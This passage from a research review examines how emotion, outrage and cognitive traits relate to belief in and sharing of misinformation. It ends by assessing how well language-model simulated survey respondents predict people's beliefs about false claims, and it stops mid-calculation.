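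Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, looked for the same link among 422 Austrians, using 24 news items about COVID-19. They found no association between positive or negative mood and the ability to tell true items from false ones. Participants rated false items 1.8 points higher out of 100 for each additional point on a five-point anxiety scale, but this result was no longer significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

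Arousal made no clear difference either, though the measure was crude. Lühring and colleagues multiplied each reported feeling by a dictionary score for how arousing the word is and averaged the results, so a person's score rose with every feeling they reported, even relaxation. They also asked about the past few days instead of the present moment, and their participants were mostly left-leaning and well educated. These differences might explain why they did not find the link. But they registered their predictions in advance, whereas the American study was exploratory, so we now have little reason to be confident that mood matters much.

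### What happens when people rely on emotion?

Martel and colleagues also ran four experiments with 3,884 Americans. They told some participants that emotion leads to good decisions and asked them to judge headlines by emotion rather than reason. Others were told that reason leads to good decisions and asked to rely on it instead. Three of the experiments also had a control group that received neither instruction. The table shows the average headline ratings implied by their statistical model, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

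| Instruction | False headlines | True headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 3.55 |
| Neither | 2.20 | 3.51 |

People told to rely on emotion believed false headlines more than the control group did, by 0.12 points. Martel and colleagues call this a 10% increase, because the control group's average was 1.20 points above the bottom of the scale. Telling people to use reason did not reduce belief in false headlines, perhaps because most of the control group already thought they were using it.

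The experiments are only moderately strong evidence. The overall test of whether the instructions affected discernment narrowly missed significance (p = .069). The fourth experiment, with 1,175 people from a different survey panel, showed no effect, possibly because fewer of them followed the instructions. Judging accuracy by emotion is also a strange instruction, and some participants may have rated how satisfying a headline felt without changing their minds about whether it was true.

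The link with people's own use of emotion was larger. Among 1,089 participants in the control groups, ratings of false headlines were 0.26 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of how much people said they had used emotion. But people answered this question after judging the headlines, so those who had believed a gripping story may have concluded that they had used emotion.

These results also bear on Kahan's theory that people use reasoning to defend their side. Participants who said they relied more on reason than on emotion were more sceptical even of falsehoods that suited their own side, which counts against the theory. But the link between relying on reason and being sceptical was only about half as strong for these falsehoods as for those that suited the other side.

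### Feelings that a headline provokes

Writers who blame emotion for the spread of fake news usually mean readers' reactions to provocative headlines rather than their mood beforehand. Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2022, *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*) studied these reactions by showing 998 Americans 16 political headlines each. Participants judged whether each headline was accurate and picked emojis to show whether they felt anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. They reported at least one of these emotions for about 70% of the false headlines and 69% of the true ones, so the false headlines were not noticeably more provocative.

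When people felt an emotion in response to a headline, their odds of believing it were about 3.3 times as high if it was true and 4.2 times as high if it was false. With those odds, a reader who believes 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones when they feel nothing would believe 83% and 51% of the headlines that provoke an emotion. Their truth sensitivity (d′) would fall only from 1.10 to 0.92, but their acceptance threshold (c) would fall from 0.29 to −0.49. Emotion is therefore associated mainly with a greater readiness to believe headlines, whether true or false, and only slightly with a poorer ability to tell them apart.

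Disgust was associated with poorer discernment, and so was happiness when the headline favoured the other side. The estimates for fear, sadness and surprise were in the same direction but not significant. Anger was associated with better discernment, but only for headlines that favoured the other side, which does not fit well with the theory that anger makes people think carelessly. Bago and colleagues point out that a South Korean study of COVID-19 claims found the opposite for anger, so the pattern may depend on the topic or the country.

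### When disbelief causes the anger

Belief can cause emotion, as well as the other way round. A parent who believes that a vaccine has killed children will be more frightened than one who thinks the story is nonsense. This alone could explain why Bago's participants reported more emotion about headlines they accepted. It could also explain why the Austrians who reacted to a false item with anxiety tended to rate it as more accurate.

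Anger is harder to interpret because people can also feel it when they recognise a falsehood. Lühring and colleagues asked participants to write down their first thought after each item. Angry words made up 3.7% of what they wrote about false items and 1.1% for true ones. Words such as "bullshit", "fake" and "nonsense" were also much more common after false items, which suggests that many participants disbelieved the misinformation and were angry about it.

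Their anger ratings fit this explanation. People who were especially good or especially bad at recognising false items were angrier about them than people in between. People who held more misconceptions about COVID-19 were angrier than others about true items and slightly less angry about false ones. Researchers can therefore infer little from an angry reaction about whether someone believes a claim, unless they also know what that person believed before.

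The same problem affects research on social media. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a study of more than 125,000 news stories that about 3 million people shared on Twitter. False stories spread further and provoked more surprise, fear and disgust than true ones. But readers of a false story could be disgusted by the events it describes or by the person spreading it. Chuai, Sergeeva and Lenzini (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, found that outrage in the replies can come from readers learning that a post is misleading.

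### Does controlling one's emotions help?

If an emotional reaction to a headline causes people to believe it, reducing the reaction should improve their judgement. Bago and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In one, they asked 331 people to hide any feelings while reading, asked 338 to adopt a detached attitude, and gave another 338 no such instruction. Overall, the instructions did not clearly improve discernment, although an unplanned comparison suggested that hiding feelings might help a little.

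They then tested the instruction to hide feelings in two experiments with about 3,000 people each and found no effect. In the later one, the instruction appeared above every headline, and excluding people who failed attention checks didn't change the result. Combining all 6,702 people who received either this instruction or none, they again found no improvement in telling true headlines from false ones.

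This is strong evidence that telling people to hide their emotions does not help, but weaker evidence that emotions do no harm. Participants were asked to behave so that an observer would not know they felt anything, which a person can do while furious. Bago and colleagues did not check whether participants felt less emotion. The instruction to be detached comes closer to testing whether emotions do harm, but only one experiment included it.

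### Outrage and sharing

Anger is more clearly linked to sharing. *When Good People Make Fake News Go Viral* describes an experiment with 184 people in which false news about climate change provoked more anger than real news. Chuai and Zhao, in *Anger can make fake news viral online*, found that false news spread more easily on Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo when it carried more anger.

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study, *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*. They define outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They analysed more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, and classified each link by the quality of its source website. They measured outrage by counting Anger reactions on Facebook and looking for outrage in the replies on Twitter.

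Links from low-quality websites provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy sources on both platforms. In three comparisons on Twitter, the odds that a reply contained outrage were 1.6 to 2.7 times as high for links from low-quality websites. The lowest figure comes from comparing links posted by the same users, so differences between audiences probably don't explain the whole gap. But some of the outrage may have come from people who recognised the articles as misleading, and low-quality websites also publish true stories.

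Posts that provoked more outrage were also shared more, whether they linked to misinformation or to trustworthy news. On Facebook the association was somewhat stronger for misinformation, while on Twitter it was stronger in two comparisons and weaker in a third. Part of the association could arise because a widely shared post reaches more people who might get angry. On Facebook, the association remained after McLoughlin and colleagues adjusted for audience size.

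They also ran an experiment in which 730 Americans said how likely they would be to share true and false headlines, some chosen to provoke outrage and some not. People were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, and the increase was about the same for true and false ones. But the outrageous headlines covered different stories from the others, so another difference, such as the stories' importance, may have contributed.

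Another 745 people judged the headlines' accuracy, and outrage had no significant effect on how well they told true from false. But McLoughlin and colleagues could not rule out a large effect. On average, participants rated true headlines 0.65 points more accurate than false ones. The 95% interval for outrage's effect on this gap runs from −0.38 to 0.68, so outrage might have removed more than half of the gap or doubled it. Outrage could also make people believe more of both kinds of headline without changing the gap.

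Facebook's data also included how often people shared a link without opening it. Links with more Anger reactions had more of these unread shares, especially when they came from misinformation sources. McLoughlin and colleagues take this as a sign that outraged people care less about accuracy. But they analysed the number of unread shares, not the proportion of shares that were unread, and a popular link will have more unread shares even if the people sharing it are no more careless than usual. They also found similar associations for Facebook's other emotional reactions, so the result is not specific to outrage.

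### Anger can speed up the decision to share

Anger and disgust may affect sharing differently. *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources* (Dolan, 2026) describes three Chinese experiments from *Moral anger accelerates misinformation sharing*, a paper by the psychologist Xiaozhe Peng and colleagues. In one, 116 students read false headlines about moral wrongs. Each student rated their anger, rated their disgust, or did a neutral task before saying whether they would share each headline. Those who rated their anger were more willing than the others to share headlines from low-credibility sources, but rating disgust had no such effect. Peng suggests that anger makes people want to confront a wrong, while disgust makes them want to avoid it.

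In another experiment, 63 students wrote about a memory that made them intensely angry and then decided whether to share 36 true and false headlines. Here the anger was a mood, since it had nothing to do with the news. The researchers analysed the students' choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence fluctuates at random until it reaches one of two limits, "share" or "don't share". For someone who starts halfway between them,

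probability of sharing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × v))

Here v is the average strength of the evidence, which is negative when it favours not sharing, and a is the decision threshold, the distance between the limits. Both are in units that set the random noise to 1. Angry students had a lower threshold, so they decided faster and on less evidence. Anger did not change how well they distinguished true headlines from false ones.

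Suppose a calm person shares 40% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. If anger halves the decision threshold (a) and leaves v unchanged, the formula gives 45% and 33%. The person shares more of both and becomes less selective, although they are no worse at weighing the evidence. A lower decision threshold makes people quicker to decide either way, rather than favouring one answer as a lower acceptance threshold (c) does. It therefore increases sharing only for headlines they would usually leave alone.

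The experiment included only 63 students, all in China, so it needs replication. Like the American experiments, it measured willingness to share rather than actual sharing on a platform.

### Why might people share more without believing more?

One reason people share false claims is that they decide hastily, but they also share things to express themselves. Sharing an outrageous story can show loyalty to a group or disapproval of a wrong, even if the story is false. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that outrage may also protect people who share a false story, because they can later say they only meant it was "outrageous if true". This is speculation, as they did not test whether other people accept the excuse.

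Reminding people to think about accuracy may stop someone who shares a false story in haste, but it will do little for someone who already knows or doesn't care that the story is false. Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026) tested another approach in *Moral Deliberation Reduces People’s Intentions to Share Headlines* and found that people were less willing to share headlines they recognised as false when they thought about whether sharing them was morally right.

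### Sensational headlines can backfire

Sensational style can make a claim less persuasive. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) showed 203 adults true and false mock social media posts, some written as clickbait. Participants rated the clickbait posts as less truthful and less credible, and were less inclined to like, comment on or share them. Clickbait lowered ratings more for true posts than for false ones, perhaps partly because false posts already had low ratings and so had less room to fall. Even so, by narrowing the gap between ratings of true and false posts, clickbait can make people worse at telling them apart while making them more sceptical overall.

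Emotional headlines can spread well, but clickbait may get fewer shares because readers notice the attempt to manipulate them. In an experiment described in a research summary from ESSEC Metalab, at a French business school, people shared highly emotional headlines more, but often inferred from clickbait that the source was trying to manipulate them. The same project analyzed 19,386 articles from 27 online publishers and found that clickbait articles had far fewer shares on average.

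In Vijaykumar's experiment, people who knew less about how news media work were more likely to find clickbait credible, and it was mainly those who knew more who engaged with it less. In the experiments reported in *You won't believe it! Truth judgments for clickbait headlines*, people found clickbait headlines more believable if they had seen them before, although the increase was smaller than for ordinary statements.

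## Are these predictors separate causes or signs of one trait?

The traits that best predict truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, are strongly correlated. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) also tend to be more open-minded, less inclined to suspect conspiracies and less impressed by grand-sounding nonsense. A single shared factor seems to account for most of the link between these traits and truth sensitivity. It does not explain why some people accept claims more readily than others, or why some favour their own side more.

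### Fifteen traits and two sets of claims

Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits in 274 Americans (141 Democrats and 133 Republicans) before showing them 80 political headlines. They then repeated the study with 222 other people, most of them British, using 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines, half with a pro-vaccine slant and half with an anti-vaccine slant. Of these participants, 122 viewed the vaccines favourably and 100 unfavourably. The researchers wanted to find traits that matter whatever the topic, so they trusted only the links that appeared in both studies.

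Four traits passed this test. The table shows how each correlates with truth sensitivity (d′) and with the share of false claims a person accepted.

| Trait | d′, political | d′, vaccines | False claims accepted, political | False claims accepted, vaccines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive reflection | .30 | .32 | −.19 | −.27 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .28 | .37 | −.31 | −.36 |
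| Bullshit receptivity | −.25 | −.22 | .29 | .24 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −.14 | −.48 | .31 | .39 |

The first three traits were linked to truth sensitivity about as strongly for vaccines as for politics. Conspiracy mentality accounted for only 2% of the variation in truth sensitivity on political headlines but 23% on vaccine statements, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. On politics, people with a stronger conspiracy mentality believed more false headlines partly because they accepted more headlines of every kind.

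### Why would random sentences predict belief in fake news?

Bullshit receptivity is the most surprising of the four predictors, because it is measured by having people rate random strings of buzzwords, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". In *Who falls for fake news?*, Pennycook and Rand use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as something produced without concern for the truth. Fabricated news also fits that definition, so they expected the same people to fall for both.

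Pennycook and Rand found this in three surveys of 1,606 Americans in total. The largest used the same 802 people as the first sample of *Lazy, not biased*. Those who found the random sentences more profound believed more false headlines, both when the headlines suited their politics (r = .17) and when they did not (r = .23). Participants also rated real motivational sayings. When Pennycook and Rand tested each set of ratings with the other held constant, only the ratings of the random sentences predicted belief in false headlines. This suggests that the link was not just due to receptive people giving high ratings in general.

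The test still seems to measure, in part, how generously people rate statements in general. *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems* pooled earlier research and found that people who were more receptive to bullshit also gave higher ratings to motivational sayings and even to mundane statements. They tended to have a stronger conspiracy mentality, more belief in the paranormal and more faith in intuition, and to score lower on cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability.

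Pennycook and Rand suspected that a single trait explained these predictors. They used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden traits that could explain why several scores correlate. In their first survey, a single factor fitted four scores. The scores' correlations with the factor, called loadings, were .58 for belief in false headlines, −.55 for the CRT, .51 for bullshit receptivity and .67 for overclaiming, which means claiming to have heard of people or scientific terms that the researchers made up. They call this trait "reflexive open-mindedness", a habit of accepting claims without questioning them. Despite the similar name, "reflective open-mindedness" is close to its opposite, the habit of questioning one's first impressions.

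However, belief in false headlines was one of the four scores that defined this factor. The analysis shows that this belief correlates with the other three scores, but the factor can't explain a belief that was used to define it.

### Separating the shared part from the rest

Hubeny and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping truth sensitivity out of the factor. They used a bifactor model, which works much like separating general academic ability from skill in particular subjects. A pupil's physics mark depends partly on an ability that also helps in history and partly on something specific to physics. Similarly, the model treats each answer on the four scales as

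answer = a × shared factor + b × factor specific to that scale + error

The model estimates the weights a and b from the correlations among the answers. Researchers can check whether the shared factor, the specific factors, or both predict truth sensitivity. The specific factors should predict it if the four traits are entirely separate causes, but only the shared factor should if the traits are only signs of one underlying trait.

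The shared factor predicted truth sensitivity in both studies. The parts specific to cognitive reflection, open-mindedness and conspiracy mentality also had some significant links with truth sensitivity, but no such link appeared in both studies. Hubeny and colleagues call the shared factor reflective open-mindedness and conclude that it is largely responsible for the links in the table.

This analysis was unplanned, and two samples of under 300 people could easily miss a weak specific link. A shared factor also doesn't have to be a single cause. If reflecting on problems gradually made people more open-minded, and open-mindedness made them less suspicious, the four scores would overlap in much the same way. Knowledge, which neither study measured, could also raise or lower all four.

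Careless answering could produce some of the overlap, but probably not all of it. Random answers on the conspiracy questionnaire average 5 out of 10, and the actual averages were 6.1 and 6.5. Careless people would therefore seem less suspicious than others, which is the wrong direction to explain the overlap. Hubeny and colleagues also excluded everyone who failed an attention check, including 72 of the 301 people who completed the vaccine study.

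The results also cast doubt on Pennycook and Rand's description of the trait. People who accept things uncritically should have a low threshold for accepting claims, but none of the four traits was reliably linked to that threshold. People low in reflective open-mindedness tend to reject more true claims as well as accept more false ones, so they are not simply gullible.

### What the 15 traits leave unexplained

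Truth sensitivity only partly determines which falsehoods a person accepts. Hubeny and colleagues compared it with the acceptance threshold and myside bias. To avoid predicting a score from itself, they calculated all three from half of the claims, used them to predict how many false claims each person accepted in the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table gives both results as the change in acceptance, in standard deviations, when one score rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay constant.

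| False claims | Truth sensitivity | Acceptance threshold | Myside bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political, congenial | −.27, −.14 | −.67, −.49 | .14, .37 |
| Political, uncongenial | −.19, −.32 | −.55, −.64 | −.52, −.35 |
| Vaccines, congenial | −.30, −.58 | −.15, −.20 | .54, .23 |
| Vaccines, uncongenial | −.42, −.04 | −.24, −.20 | −.62, −.48 |

The threshold mattered most for political headlines, but myside bias mattered more than the threshold for vaccine statements. A low threshold is just a readiness to accept claims, so these figures don't show what causes people to believe falsehoods. But each person's readiness was consistent from one half of the claims to the other, so it is something about the person that a trait might predict.

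Yet no trait reliably predicted either score in both studies. Six traits were linked to the threshold in the political study, most strongly conspiracy mentality (−.23), but none was in the vaccine study. Hubeny and colleagues had expected ten of the 15 traits to predict myside bias, based on theories of motivated reasoning and prior beliefs. Need to belong came closest to a consistent result, but in the opposite direction to their prediction. People with a stronger need to belong showed slightly less bias in both studies (−.13 and −.16), although they were expected to be especially protective of their group's beliefs. These links were no longer significant after adjustment for party or attitude to vaccines, although the first barely changed (−.12).

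The links may be missing because a person's threshold depends on the topic. Someone could be quick to believe political news and slow to believe anything about vaccines. Hubeny and colleagues could not check this because the two studies had different participants. Thresholds also varied only half as much between people for vaccine statements as for political headlines, which left less for any trait to predict. Noisy measurement is a poor explanation, at least in the political study, where the threshold and myside bias scores were both more reliable than the truth sensitivity score.

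An Italian study found a similar gap by another method. In *Breaking (Fake) News*, Ceccarini, Capuozzo and colleagues (2023) had 651 people judge COVID-19 headlines during Italy's lockdown and 460 people judge political headlines a year later. They used 14 predictors, taken from demographic questions and four questionnaires, to predict who could tell true political headlines from false ones, then looked for the smallest set that would do almost as well.

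Eight of the 14 predictors explained 33% of the variance in discernment, almost as much as the 35% explained by all 14. The eight were age, gender, education, political orientation, preference for traditional norms, conspiracy beliefs, critical news reading and magical thinking. They also explained 32% for the COVID-19 headlines, after Ceccarini and colleagues re-estimated their weights. But all 14 predictors explained only about 10% of the variance in how readily people believed headlines overall, true or false, and the best small set was different for each topic.

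Confidence may be part of the missing explanation. In the Italian study, a self-belief score, which Ceccarini and colleagues treat as a sign that people claim to know more than they do, was the only predictor to appear in the best small set for both topics. People with higher scores were more inclined to believe headlines in general, but the score alone explained no more than 5% of the variance. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* cites another study in which confidence in one's beliefs robustly predicted bias about COVID-19 vaccines. That fits the view that people rely more on prior beliefs they hold firmly.

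Hubeny and colleagues argue that analytic reasoning may reduce belief in misinformation among people who are bad at telling true from false, but is unlikely to do so among those who believe falsehoods because they accept claims too easily or favour their own side.

### Personality, humility and moral values

Neither self-esteem nor any of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) was reliably linked to any of the three scores. Self-esteem's correlations with truth sensitivity were .06 and .00. People with low self-esteem did not show greater myside bias, although they should if people defend their beliefs to feel better about themselves.

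This conflicts with a review of earlier research, *Personality and misinformation* (2023), which concludes that extraverted people, and those low in conscientiousness or agreeableness, tend to believe and share more misinformation. The two can be partly reconciled because Hubeny and colleagues' rule requires significance in both studies, so it often misses weak correlations. With samples of their size, a true correlation of .30 would almost always be significant in both studies, but one of .15 would be significant in both less than half the time, and one of .10 only about one time in eight. More extraverted people had slightly lower truth sensitivity in both studies (−.10 and −.11), but neither correlation was significant. Conscientious people, however, were no better than others at telling true from false.

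Narcissism is harder to classify. Hubeny and colleagues measured grandiose narcissism with a questionnaire in which people choose between statements such as "I think I am a special person" and more modest alternatives. Narcissism correlated with lower truth sensitivity in both studies (−.24 and −.23). But the second correlation shrank to −.09 after adjustment for attitude to vaccines, so they don't count the link as reliable. That may be too strict. If narcissism leads people to believe falsehoods about vaccines, and those falsehoods turn them against vaccination, the adjustment removes part of the effect being tested. But the link with conspiracy mentality remained after the same adjustment.

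People with more **intellectual humility**, the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong, tended to believe fewer false political headlines (−.17) but not fewer false vaccine statements (−.01). Humility did not significantly predict truth sensitivity in either study. *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity* (Bowes and Fazio, 2024) pooled 27 papers with 33,814 participants and found a small average correlation of −.15 between it and belief in misinformation. The links were stronger for questionnaires that also measure how people treat those who disagree with them. Hubeny and colleagues' six-item scale measures only doubt about one's own views.

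Humility may help indirectly, by making people look at the other side's evidence. *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs* (Gollwitzer, 2024) found that exploring opposing information predicted moving away from inaccurate health and political beliefs, but humility did not predict this change directly. People have nothing to look up in a headline test, so the test would miss any such benefit.

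Hubeny and colleagues did not measure moral values, such as how much people care about loyalty or fairness. The closest measure is the preference for traditional norms in the Italian study. This preference and political orientation were both among the eight predictors of discernment, so it seems to add something beyond politics. But it is weak evidence about moral values in general, because it comes from a scale of right-wing authoritarianism and Ceccarini and colleagues attribute part of its influence on overall belief in COVID-19 news to partisan bias.

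### When a scale of false beliefs predicts false beliefs

The 2026 study of cognitive load tested 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all of them students. They judged 32 COVID-19 headlines, 16 true and 16 false, and completed seven measures of thinking and belief. Three of these came from a scale of unfounded beliefs, and two measured naïve scepticism, the habit of dismissing official sources without weighing the evidence.

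| Measure | False headlines accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in pseudoscience | .40 | −.37 | −.18 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | .30 | −.30 | −.17 |
| Naïve scepticism about government and press | .28 | −.25 | −.12 |
| Naïve scepticism about science | .28 | −.24 | −.14 |
| Bullshit receptivity | .28 | −.21 | −.19 |
| Belief in the paranormal | .25 | −.22 | −.11 |
| Cognitive reflection | −.17 | .18 | −.02 |

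Belief in pseudoscience was the strongest predictor, but the pseudoscience scale measures agreement with unfounded claims about science, and the headline task measures belief in false claims about a virus. The correlation shows that people who hold some false beliefs about science tend to hold others, which is useful for prediction but explains little. The CRT and the random sentences avoid this overlap because neither involves health or news, and both were more weakly linked to truth sensitivity.

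Overlapping content could also explain why conspiracy mentality predicted truth sensitivity much better for vaccines than for politics. Governments and health agencies promote vaccines, so someone who thinks officials hide the truth has a reason to doubt many true statements about vaccines. The same suspicion gives them less reason to believe pro-Democrat headlines over pro-Republican ones, or the reverse.

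Still, one belief can cause another. Ceccarini and colleagues note that Italians received contradictory news during the lockdown, which gave them reason to fall back on their prior beliefs. Someone who already believed in secret plots or magic would then find many false stories plausible, even if they reasoned as well as other people. The researchers conclude that better education might help more than exercises in careful thinking. They call the argument speculative, and it doesn't explain why people held the earlier beliefs.

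A teaching experiment could help distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers could teach a random half of a class why one pseudoscientific treatment doesn't work, then test everyone on headlines about related and unrelated subjects. If the beliefs themselves make people more susceptible to false claims, the lesson should help mainly with the related headlines.

We can't tell from the Chilean data which of the seven measures matter independently. Together they explained 26% of the variance in how many false headlines people accepted, and the pseudoscience measure alone explained 16%. But the measures were so closely correlated that some links disappeared or reversed when the researchers put all seven into one model, and they declined to interpret the separate effects. The measures were also weakly linked to a lower acceptance threshold, which partly contradicts Hubeny and colleagues' finding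 that traits don't predict the threshold. A larger sample can detect links that theirs would have missed.

The researchers also tested whether distraction makes people easier to fool. For half of the headlines, participants had to remember a five-digit number while judging. They accepted 9.2% of false headlines with this memory load and 8.4% without it, which was not a significant difference. Bago and colleagues, who combined a memory task with a seven-second limit, found that people believed more falsehoods under those conditions. The Chilean students took 0.7 seconds longer per headline when they had a number to remember, which may have made up for the distraction. The headlines were also very easy for them (the average d′ was 2.8), so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of the load or a link between any trait and mistakes.

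### How much can one trait tell about one person?

If two measures correlate at .30, about the strength of the link between cognitive reflection and truth sensitivity, one explains 9% of the variance in the other. To show what this means for individuals, Mõttus, in *Does a correlation say anything about an individual?*, divides people into equal thirds on each measure. Of those in the top third on one measure, 45.7% are in the top third on the other, 32.6% are in the middle third and 21.7% are in the bottom third. With no correlation, each figure would be 33.3%. People in the middle third on one measure are almost equally likely to be in any third on the other.

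The scores in Hubeny and colleagues' political study show the same thing. The average d′ was 0.52 and the standard deviation was 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, 95% of people fall between −0.44 and 1.48, and the best guess for someone whose CRT score is unknown is the average. For someone one standard deviation above average on the CRT, the best guess rises to 0.67 and the range becomes −0.25 to 1.58. That range is only 5% narrower, and it still includes people who can't tell true headlines from false ones at all.

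Adding other traits improves prediction less than one might hope because the traits overlap. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) reports that a correlation has to exceed .40 before someone in the top third on one measure is more likely than not to be in the top third on the other. The eight predictors in the Italian study together explain 33% of the variance in discernment, which is equivalent to a correlation of about .57. At that strength, 55% to 60% of the people predicted to be in the top third for discernment would belong there.

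A campaign that used the CRT to find people who need help would run into the same limit. If it trained the third of people with the lowest CRT scores, it would reach only about 46% of those in the bottom third for truth sensitivity, compared with about 33% if it chose the same number of people at random.

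## Can a language model predict what a person with given traits will believe?

A language model can come close to a population's average answers about false claims, but it predicts individual people's beliefs only weakly, partly because the profiles it is given contain little of what makes those beliefs differ. Even among real people, traits such as open-mindedness and conspiracy mentality leave most of that variation unexplained.

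### How researchers make a simulated respondent

Researchers create a simulated respondent by giving a language model a person's profile and telling it to answer a survey as that person. The profile may list only age, education and politics, or include a whole personality test. The researchers then present a claim, such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals", and ask the model to rate it from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate). They repeat this for every profile and analyse the answers as if people had given them.

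*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of simulating people with language models to Argyle and colleagues, who showed that models given demographic profiles could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. Simulation is attractive mainly because it is fast and cheap. It also has an ethical advantage for misinformation research, which Ma, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simulated Misinformation Susceptibility (SMISTS)*. Researchers could test a new falsehood, and ways of countering it, without exposing anyone to it.

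### Averages, individuals and relations between variables

A simulation can match a group's average answers, predict which individuals believe more than others, or reproduce relations between variables, such as the link between trust in science and disbelief. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. If a model produced the real answers of 1,000 people but assigned them to profiles at random, the averages would be exactly right, but the individual predictions would be no better than chance and the links between traits and beliefs would disappear.

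Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured all three using a May 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a scale of 1 to 4. The profiles included demographics, thinking style and exposure to information. The researchers set aside 74 people as a pilot sample and simulated the other 1,392. The table shows four of their methods. The last two columns cover how 12 traits relate to discernment, defined here as the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims.

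| | Average rating of false claims | Average rating of true claims | Correlation with real people's discernment | Links in the right direction | Strength of links (people = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 2.04 | 3.13 | | | |
| Profile only, all claims in one prompt | 1.77 | 3.45 | .12 | 7 of 12 | 1.07 |
| Profile only, one claim per prompt | 2.01 | 2.98 | .31 | 10 of 12 | 1.48 |
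| Profile and five people's answers as examples, one claim per prompt | 2.02 | 3.13 | .27 | 11 of 12 | 0.85 |
| Model trained on the pilot sample | 2.01 | 3.23 | .37 | 11 of 12 | 1.28 |

The method with five examples matched the averages almost exactly but accounted for only 7% of the variation in discernment between people. The trained model, which had an added component that chose among the fixed answer options, predicted individuals best, accounting for 14%. When the same model was trained to write out its answer instead, the correlation was only .17. Putting all the claims in one prompt produced links of about the right average strength, but five of the 12 were in the wrong direction.

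Even a perfect simulation would not reach a correlation of 1, because a discernment score based on 36 ratings contains some error. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because the two that learned from real answers both used the same pilot sample of 74 people. Anyone with a pilot sample could instead fit an ordinary statistical model to it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a test in which a statistical method that used no language model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

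### Three surveys with personal networks

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave language models the profiles of people who had taken one of three online surveys, and had the models judge the same false claims as those people. In 2020, 708 South Koreans judged five political claims, such as that their government was sending masks to China while its own hospitals ran short. In 2023, 486 Americans judged five claims about health, and in 2025, 377 Americans judged three about climate change.

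Each profile described the person's demographics, attitudes and habits, and personal network. Attitudes and habits included political leaning and social media use, and in two of the surveys also trust in science and health literacy. Participants had named people they regularly talked to, described them, and said how well these contacts knew one another. The researchers could use these answers to calculate measures such as the network's size, the contacts' average age, and the network's density, which is the share of possible ties between contacts that exist.

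The team used 13 settings. Five were reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the other eight came from running four chat models with and without an instruction to write out their reasoning. The team asked about belief and sharing in separate prompts. The table compares real people with the average of all 13 settings under the original prompt.

| | Health | Climate | Korean politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
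| Correlation of belief with sharing, people | .606 | .418 | .342 |
| Correlation of belief with sharing, simulated | .925 | .956 | .749 |
| R² for belief, people | .069 | .102 | .228 |
| R² for belief, simulated | .831 | .759 | .740 |
| R² for sharing, people | .191 | .205 | .042 |
| R² for sharing, simulated | .862 | .752 | .580 |
| Correlation of simulated with real belief | .244 | .293 | .316 |
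| Correlation of simulated with real sharing | .279 | .154 | .020 |

The R² figures come from linear regressions that predict answers from the profile, tested on respondents not used to fit them. R² ranges from .042 to .228 for real people and from .580 to .862 for simulated ones. Two other prompt formats, one with the network at the end of the profile and one with summary scores instead of individual answers, raised the top figure to .874.

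Some of this excess is unavoidable. A real person's answer also depends on things that no profile records, such as a conversation last week or a half-remembered article. A simulated respondent's answer is based only on the profile and the model's training, so a realistic simulation would have to add the right amount of random variation. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also reports that simulated opinions often vary too little.

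Judging by the simulated data alone, a few traits almost determine what a person believes, and people share nearly everything they believe and little else. In reality, people are often willing to share headlines that few of them would call accurate.

The square root of the human R² is roughly the correlation between the regression's predictions and people's answers, which gives a benchmark for the simulations. For belief, the regression's correlations are .26 on health, .32 on climate and .48 on Korean politics. The simulations reached .24, .29 and .32, although the models had seen none of the answers. On health and climate, then, the models predicted belief from the profiles about as well as a regression fitted to the survey itself. They did much worse on sharing, where the regression's correlations would be .44, .45 and .20.

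### Does averaging over models inflate the figures?

Choi, Young and Ferrara averaged the answers from the 13 settings before calculating R² and the correlation between belief and sharing. This makes the comparison with people unfair, because each real person answered once, whereas each simulated answer is an average of 13. Averaging cancels out the quirks of individual models, so the averaged answers follow the profile more closely than a typical model's would.

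The study gives no R² for single models, but its appendix reports how well each setting's answers correlate with people's, which allows a rough estimate. On health beliefs, the 13 correlations average .17, while the combined answers reach .244. If averaging only removed random variation, then

R² of one setting = R² of the average × (correlation for one setting ÷ correlation for the average)²

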